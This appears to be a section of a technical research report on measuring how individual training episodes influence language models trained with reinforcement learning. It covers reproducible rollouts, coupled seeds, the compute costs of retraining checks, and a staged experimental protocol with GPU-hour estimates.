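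Language-model training usually involves two programs, a fast inference engine that writes the replies and a training engine that computes the gradients. They round differently, so the probabilities the training engine computes for a reply differ slightly from those used to generate it. Both runs can have the same mismatch, so it doesn't by itself break the coupling. However, *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that it can destabilize training in a wide range of set-ups, and an unstable run is likely to magnify small differences. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, the reward collapsed partway through training when nothing corrected for the mismatch. Training went smoothly with a correction, and also when the two engines matched exactly.

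Large training systems often have some workers generate replies while others update the model, to keep all the processors busy. Which version of the policy produces a reply then depends on how fast each machine happens to run, which no random seed controls. The simplest remedy is to alternate strictly between generating and updating. One could instead record which policy version produced each reply and which replies entered each update, then impose the same schedule on both runs.

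### Reproducible training and its price

Reinforcement learning runs can now be repeated exactly, at least for models of moderate size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes two separate GRPO runs on an eight-billion-parameter model that produced identical training curves. The deterministic sampler in SGLang, an inference engine, uses seeded Gumbel noise. LMSYS also had to choose deterministic versions of several training operations, including the backward pass of the attention layers. The sampler guarantees the same token for the same inputs and seed. Coupling two different policies also requires the noise to stay the same when the probabilities change, which should be checked before using the sampler for this.

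Xin and colleagues produced seeded rollouts of models with up to 70 billion parameters that were identical to the last digit even when run alongside different requests. The rollouts match only while certain kernel settings stay fixed, so both runs in a coupled pair must use the same settings. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also reports using deterministic kernels whose results don't depend on the batch, from pre-training through inference, and describes their overhead as minimal.

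| Source | What was timed | Time relative to normal |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | short replies, 8B model | 1.6× |
| LMSYS | rollouts, 8B model | 1.34× on average |
| vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* | whole training run, 1.7B model | 2.4× |
| Xin and colleagues | time per output token, 30B and 70B models | 1.04–1.17× |
| Xin and colleagues | whole training step | up to 1.18× |

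The figures come from different models, hardware and workloads, so they can't be used to rank the systems. The run in the third row also matched its training engine to its inference engine exactly and alternated between the two. The vLLM project says this alternation is uncommon at large scale.

### Two tests to run first

Before removing anything, the researcher should rerun the program unchanged from the saved checkpoint with the same seed. Every token and every parameter should be identical to the first run. Comparing a checksum of the parameters after each update is better than comparing reward curves, because small differences can be invisible on a plot. If the first mismatch is a token generated while the parameters still match, it points to the inference engine. If the parameters differ first, after training on identical replies, that points to the training engine.

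This test can pass even when the kernels' results depend on the batch, because an unchanged rerun sends the inference server exactly the same requests and, as Thinking Machines Lab notes, the server then returns exactly the same output. A second rerun should therefore generate replies to a few extra prompts alongside the real ones and discard them before training. The difference between runs should still be zero. If it isn't, the other requests in a batch are changing how a reply's computation is rounded, and the same will happen when a removal changes the length of a reply.

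If two unchanged runs with the same seed can't be made to match exactly, several such pairs, each with a different seed, can be used to estimate a rough ceiling for $\rho$. The ceiling is the correlation, across pairs, between the two runs' values of the target function, because removing an episode is unlikely to bring the runs closer together.

The other test is a plot of $\rho$ against the horizon:

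1. Choose a removal of the size that the real check will use.
2. Train 20 to 50 coupled pairs from the checkpoint, each with its own seed.
3. Save every policy after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 rounds, and continue to the full horizon if the budget allows.
4. Measure the target function for all the saved policies, with matching random draws within each pair.
5. At each horizon, plot the correlation across seeds, together with the average difference and its standard error.

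The same training runs supply every point on the plot, so only the evaluations require extra computation. Small samples leave considerable uncertainty, since a measured correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.77 with 20 pairs and 0.26 to 0.68 with 50. Step 5 includes the average difference because a short horizon with a high $\rho$ may not be the best choice. The effect may be too small to matter after one round, and Liu and colleagues found samples whose effect changed sign over longer horizons.

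The plot can then decide between coupled and independent seeds. Suppose that exact reproducibility makes each run take $s$ times as long. With equal numbers of runs with and without the episode, coupling saves compute only if

$$s\,(1-\rho) < 1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \rho > 1-\frac{1}{s}.$$

Shared seeds beat independent seeds only if $\rho$ exceeds 0.58 at the 2.4-fold slowdown that vLLM measured, or 0.15 at the 1.18-fold slowdown of Xin and colleagues. Independent seeds are harder to beat if many episodes share a very large control group. Even the regression-adjusted difference then needs $\rho$ above $\sqrt{1-1/s}$ for a slowdown of $s$, which is 0.76 and 0.39 in these two cases.

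A researcher can also share the random numbers without using the slower kernels. Rounding will then reduce $\rho$, but the coupling takes almost no extra compute. If $\rho$ is 0.5 with the ordinary kernels, a 1.18-fold slowdown is worthwhile only if exact reproducibility raises $\rho$ above 0.58.

Independent seeds are the better choice if $\rho$ is below these thresholds at the horizon of interest, especially if negative. If the unchanged reruns were not exact, it makes sense to fix the numerical differences and measure $\rho$ again before giving up on coupling. If they were exact, a low $\rho$ means the two training runs really do diverge. The researcher could still couple over a shorter horizon, or replay the recorded rollouts to prevent this, but both would measure a different effect from the one that independent runs estimate.

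## What retraining checks cost for language models

Even when coupling works well, a group test takes thousands of reruns. Its cost depends on a few choices:

$$\text{cost} = K\,(JR + N)\,(Hc + e).$$

At each of $K$ checkpoints, the researcher removes $J$ groups of episodes one at a time, repeats each removal $R$ times, and adds $N$ baseline runs with nothing removed. Every run continues for $H$ rounds at a cost of $c$ per round, and evaluating the resulting policy costs $e$.

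For each simulated robot, the group test of Liu and colleagues used 100 groups, 32 repeats and three seeds, or 9,600 retrainings of two rounds each. The networks are small, and by their timings an ordinary round takes 19 seconds for Ant and 18 for HalfCheetah. At that rate, one machine could do all the retraining for either robot in about 100 hours.

Liu and colleagues did not run this retraining test on their language model. They and Hu and colleagues instead judge their language-model attribution scores by how much training improves when the scores are used to filter data. No one seems to have published an LDS for online reinforcement learning on a language model. Hu and colleagues rule out attribution methods that rely on retraining because they require too much compute. But 9,600 reruns of two rounds each total 19,200 rounds, equivalent to 64 of the 300-round toxicity runs, and Liu and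 colleagues trained nine models for their toxicity comparison. Testing from one checkpoint instead of three would have taken about 21 runs' worth of training, which is a lot but still feasible.

### Leaving out every episode in turn

Testing every episode separately takes much more computation, because a longer run has more episodes to remove and each retraining takes longer. Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?*, calculate the amount of retraining for agents that keep learning from all their past experiences. Such an agent adds one experience per training iteration, so it has about $I$ experiences after $I$ iterations. Retraining without each one takes $I$ iterations, or about $I^2$ in total. They give a typical range for $I$ of a thousand to a million.

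One paper estimates that leave-one-out retraining for Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, would take more than 462 days. The paper's own method takes about a day and a half. It uses each experience to train only a random half of the network's parameters, then estimates the experience's influence by switching to the other half. The 462-day estimate looks far too low for deleting experiences one at a time. The run had 1.5 million iterations, and repeating it 1.5 million times would take more than 6,000 years at the measured speed. The estimate fits about 300 retraining runs, each leaving out a block of 5,000 experiences.

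Although PPO discards its buffer after every round, the compute needed for retraining checks still grows with the square of the number of training rounds. The toxicity run of Liu and colleagues produced 64 answers in each of 300 rounds. Rerunning training once without each answer, starting from a checkpoint at the round that used it, would take 19,200 reruns averaging 150 rounds each. This equals 9,600 full runs, half the compute of restarting from the beginning each time. Stopping every rerun after two rounds reduces the total to 128 full runs and makes the compute grow in proportion to the length of training. Even so, one rerun per answer is far too few to measure the small effect of removing a single answer.

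### What a training run costs

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists open reinforcement learning runs costing from \$42, for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to \$103,000, for one with 32 billion. Many of these figures are estimates based on training scripts and rental prices.

Some of the cheapest runs use LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small added set called an adapter. Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), in *Tina*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way on two processors that rent for about \$1 an hour each. Training their best model took 450 steps and cost \$8. *Can A Gamer Train A Mathematical Reasoning Model?* (2025) reports a LoRA run with GRPO that took just over 24 hours on one gaming card. A mid-range example is *ExpLang* (2026), a study of models that choose which language to reason in, where 200 steps of GRPO took about 20 hours on eight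 data-centre processors. At the top of the range, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor).

The last column shows the training cost of 3,200 reruns of two rounds each, the design Liu and colleagues used for a single seed.

| Source | Processor | GPU-hours per run | Steps | GPU-hours per step | 3,200 short reruns |
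|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | L40S | 8 | 450 | 0.018 | 114 |
| *ExpLang* | H200 | 160 | 200 | 0.8 | 5,120 |
| Khatri and colleagues | GB200 | 100,000 | 7,400 | 13.5 | 86,000 |

These processors differ greatly in speed, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The table also counts each step as one round, which is only approximate for Khatri and colleagues, whose system generates answers while it updates the model.

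If every rerun covered the whole of training, the *ExpLang* set-up would need 512,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues report a little over 400,000 GPU-hours for their entire study, though on faster processors.

### Evaluation can cost more than training

When reruns are short, measuring the target function may take most of the budget. Wang and colleagues needed about one GPU-hour to evaluate a model on six benchmarks. Evaluating 3,200 models this way would cost about \$3,200, compared with \$114 for the two rounds of training that produced them. Khatri and colleagues validate on 1,000 prompts with 16 answers each, which is as many answers as about 21 training steps produce at their standard batch size.

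Suppose that the target varies between training runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and between single answers with a standard deviation of $s$. If training a rerun costs $a$ and each evaluation answer costs $b$, the most efficient number of answers per policy is

$$m = \frac{s}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{a}{b}}.$$

For a behaviour with a 10% rate, $s$ is 30 percentage points. In *ExpLang*, two rounds of training use 512 answers. If an evaluation answer takes as much compute as a training answer, the best number of evaluation answers per policy is about 340 when $\sigma$ is 2 points and about 1,360 when it is 0.5. Runs that have been separate for only two rounds probably differ by less than 2 points, so 1,000 answers per policy is reasonable for planning. In the *ExpLang* set-up, generating those answers would take at most 3.1 GPU-hours per policy, or 10,000 for 3,200 policies. The whole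 check would then take about 15,100 GPU-hours, two-thirds of it for evaluation.

Calculating the probabilities of a fixed set of answers takes much less compute than generating new ones. This works for the surrogate for return that Liu and colleagues use, but less well for a behaviour such as flattery, because a small shift in the probability of a few flattering answers may be a poor indicator of how often the model flatters its users.

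### Forked runs and short horizons

Using forked runs loses almost nothing, because an episode's effect is defined only for a run that has already collected it. But the researcher must save everything that affects later training. In Khatri and colleagues' system, this includes half-written answers, because the model can change while an answer is in progress. It also includes each prompt's past success rate, because the system stops using prompts that the model answers correctly at least 90% of the time.

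Using a short horizon saves far more computation, but it can give the wrong answer. In LunarLander, a simulated moon landing, Liu and colleagues show two samples whose effect changed from harmful to beneficial as the horizon grew. They describe one kind of reversal in which a sample that stabilizes the lander seems harmful over a short horizon but improves later behaviour. Other samples changed from beneficial to harmful.

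A two-round check would give the wrong sign for samples whose effect later reverses, and repeating the check would make the estimate more precise without correcting the sign. Two examples don't show how common reversals are, and a language model that writes one short answer per prompt may behave quite differently from an agent trained to land a spacecraft on the moon. Finding out how often reversals happen in language models would require following at least some groups for more than two rounds.

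Liu and colleagues also varied the horizon of their filtering method from one to ten rounds on Ant and HalfCheetah. Results improved up to about five rounds, then levelled off or got slightly worse. This suggests that the first few rounds contain most of the useful information on these tasks, though the method trains on recorded rollouts, which fit the changed policy less well as the horizon grows.

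A good compromise is to follow most groups for a short time and a few for much longer. Following one group in ten for 20 rounds takes as much training as following all of them for two. If the short-term and long-term effects of those few groups correlate strongly after allowing for noise, the short follow-up is probably enough for the rest.

Extrapolating from the early part of each run instead would be too imprecise to detect the effect of most episodes. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of each run and predicted the next 8,000 well, but the final success rates they extrapolated from three identical runs still had an error margin of two percentage points. They also found that small batches could look better early in training and fall behind later, so even large early differences can be misleading.

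### Adapters and smaller models

Using an adapter in the reruns doesn't weaken the check if the original run also used one, as the toxicity runs of Liu and colleagues did. But if the original run trained all the weights, reruns with an adapter measure the effect the episode would have had under a different training procedure.

The evidence that adapters work well concerns final performance. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites a study in which PPO with LoRA matched or slightly beat full training on a seven-billion-parameter model. But two models can reach the same score after learning different things from the same episodes. Wang and colleagues suggest that LoRA mainly teaches a model the format of good reasoning and leaves its knowledge largely intact. If they are right, a retraining check that uses adapters might miss the effect of an episode that taught the model a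 fact, even if it can detect the effect of one that taught a format.

The saving may also be smaller than it looks. In *RAGEN* (2025), a study of language-model agents, LoRA cut memory use from 48% of the processor's capacity to 23%, with comparable success on a simple puzzle. The paper reports a success rate of about 0.2%. Unless this is a misprint, both versions failed too often for the comparison to mean much. Using less memory lets a researcher run the model on cheaper processors, but the model still has to generate every answer.

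Using a smaller model reduces every term in the cost formula, but it changes the question even more. The small model wouldn't have written the large model's answers, so a researcher can't use it to test the influence of a particular answer. The researcher can test whether an attribution method works on the small model, but then has to assume that it also works on the large one. Effects can depend on the model. Khatri and colleagues found that more precise arithmetic in the last layer made little difference to their eight-billion-parameter model under their final recipe, but clearly helped a larger one.

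### Larger units, shared baselines and early stopping

Removing all the answers to a prompt, or all the prompts from one source, needs fewer runs, but the result can't show which answer mattered.

Removal runs from the same checkpoint can share baseline runs, so 32 baseline runs add only 1% to the compute needed for 3,200 removal runs. Every new checkpoint needs its own baseline runs.

The researcher can usually skip retraining runs for GRPO prompts whose answers all earned the same reward, except for a few kept as placebos.

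Stopping a comparison early because it seems uninformative is riskier. A researcher who checks for an effect at five equally spaced points, and stops at the first result that passes the usual 5% test, will report an effect about 14% of the time when there is none. Raising the threshold from 1.96 to 2.41 standard errors at every check brings that rate back to 5%. In a group test, dropping the groups whose effects look small would leave mostly extreme results and could inflate the correlation. It is safer to decide whether to stop the whole test based on how well the repeats agree, without considering how well the scores are doing.

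### More groups or more repeats

For a fixed number of runs $JR$, using more groups and fewer repeats makes a relationship easier to detect, and coupling increases this advantage. Let $r$ be the correlation between the scores and the true group effects, $\tau$ the standard deviation of those effects, and $\rho$ the correlation between coupled runs. If $r$ is small, the expected LDS lies about

$$\frac{r\,\sqrt{JR}}{\sqrt{R+(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2/\tau^2}}$$

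standard errors above zero. The table shows this number for 3,200 runs, $r=0.27$ and $\tau^2=\sigma^2/32$.

| Groups × repeats | $\rho=0$ | $\rho=0.5$ | $\rho=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 32 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 400 × 8 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| 1,600 × 2 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 6.7 |

Without coupling, eight repeats are almost as good as two for detecting a relationship, and better for estimating the ceiling. Two uncoupled repeats would correlate at only about 0.03, with a standard error of 0.025, so the ceiling would be hard to distinguish from zero. With eight, the two halves would correlate at about 0.11, with a standard error of 0.05 for a single split. With seeds coupled at $\rho=0.9$, two repeats correlate at 0.24, and further repeats are mostly a waste. Eight repeats therefore seem about right for independent seeds, and two for strongly coupled ones.

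The table's figures apply when a round contains many separate units. A language-model round may contain few, since 256 answers in groups of eight come from only 32 prompts. With 32 prompts, useless scores would typically correlate with the true effects at about 0.18, positive or negative, by chance. Removing more groups would only make the estimates of the same 32 effects more precise. Spreading the same runs over 16 checkpoints would give 512 prompts and reduce these chance correlations to about 0.04. For judging a method in general, it is therefore usually better to use retraining runs on more checkpoints than on more groups from one round.

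### A staged protocol

The group test takes most of the compute, so it makes sense to start with small tests that could show the group test isn't worth running. The plan below is based on the compute requirements of the *ExpLang* set-up.

1. **Noise pilot.** Train 20 unaltered runs from one checkpoint with different seeds, and measure the target after 2, 4, 8 and 16 rounds. The spread at each horizon shows how large an effect the budget could detect. If the program computes each random draw from a label, these runs can also serve as baselines later.
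2. **Unchanged rerun.** Repeat one of those runs twice with the same seed, adding a few dummy prompts to the server's workload the second time. If the parameters don't match exactly, fix the cause, or accept weaker coupling.
3. **Planted episodes.** Give extra reward to a few answers for containing a nonsense word, as Nautiyal did. Train 20 coupled pairs with and without those answers for 16 rounds. Removing them should make the word less common, and the scores should rank them near the top and above what gradient size alone would predict. The pairs also give a first estimate of $\rho$ at each horizon. If the check can't detect a strong planted effect, it won't detect a natural one.
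4. **Group removals.** Remove 100 groups of prompts at each of 16 checkpoints, with two coupled repeats. Follow them for two rounds, and one in twenty for 16. If coupling failed in the earlier stages, use 25 groups and eight repeats. Pause after four checkpoints, and change the design if the repeats don't agree at all.
5. **Single episodes.** Choose ten answers from the first checkpoint, including some with high, low and near-zero scores. Remove each one in 30 runs that share seeds with the baselines, ten of which are new. At $\rho=0.99$, this can detect an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations, and at $\rho=0.9$ about 0.23.

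| Stage | Rounds of training | Policies evaluated | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise pilot | 320 | 80 | 506 |
| Unchanged rerun | 32 | 0 | 26 |
| Planted episodes | 640 | 160 | 1,012 |
| Group removals | 8,640 | 3,360 | 17,412 |
| Single episodes | 620 | 310 | 1,465 |
| Total | 10,252 | 3,910 | 20,421 |

The total is about 128 full training runs, and the three stages before the group test account for less than 8% of it. At the prices Wang and colleagues paid for their 1.5-billion-parameter model, the same plan would cost about \$4,100, including \$3,900 for evaluation. Exact reproducibility would add to the training cost, but at this scale a university group could probably afford to compute the first LDS for a language model trained with online reinforcement learning.
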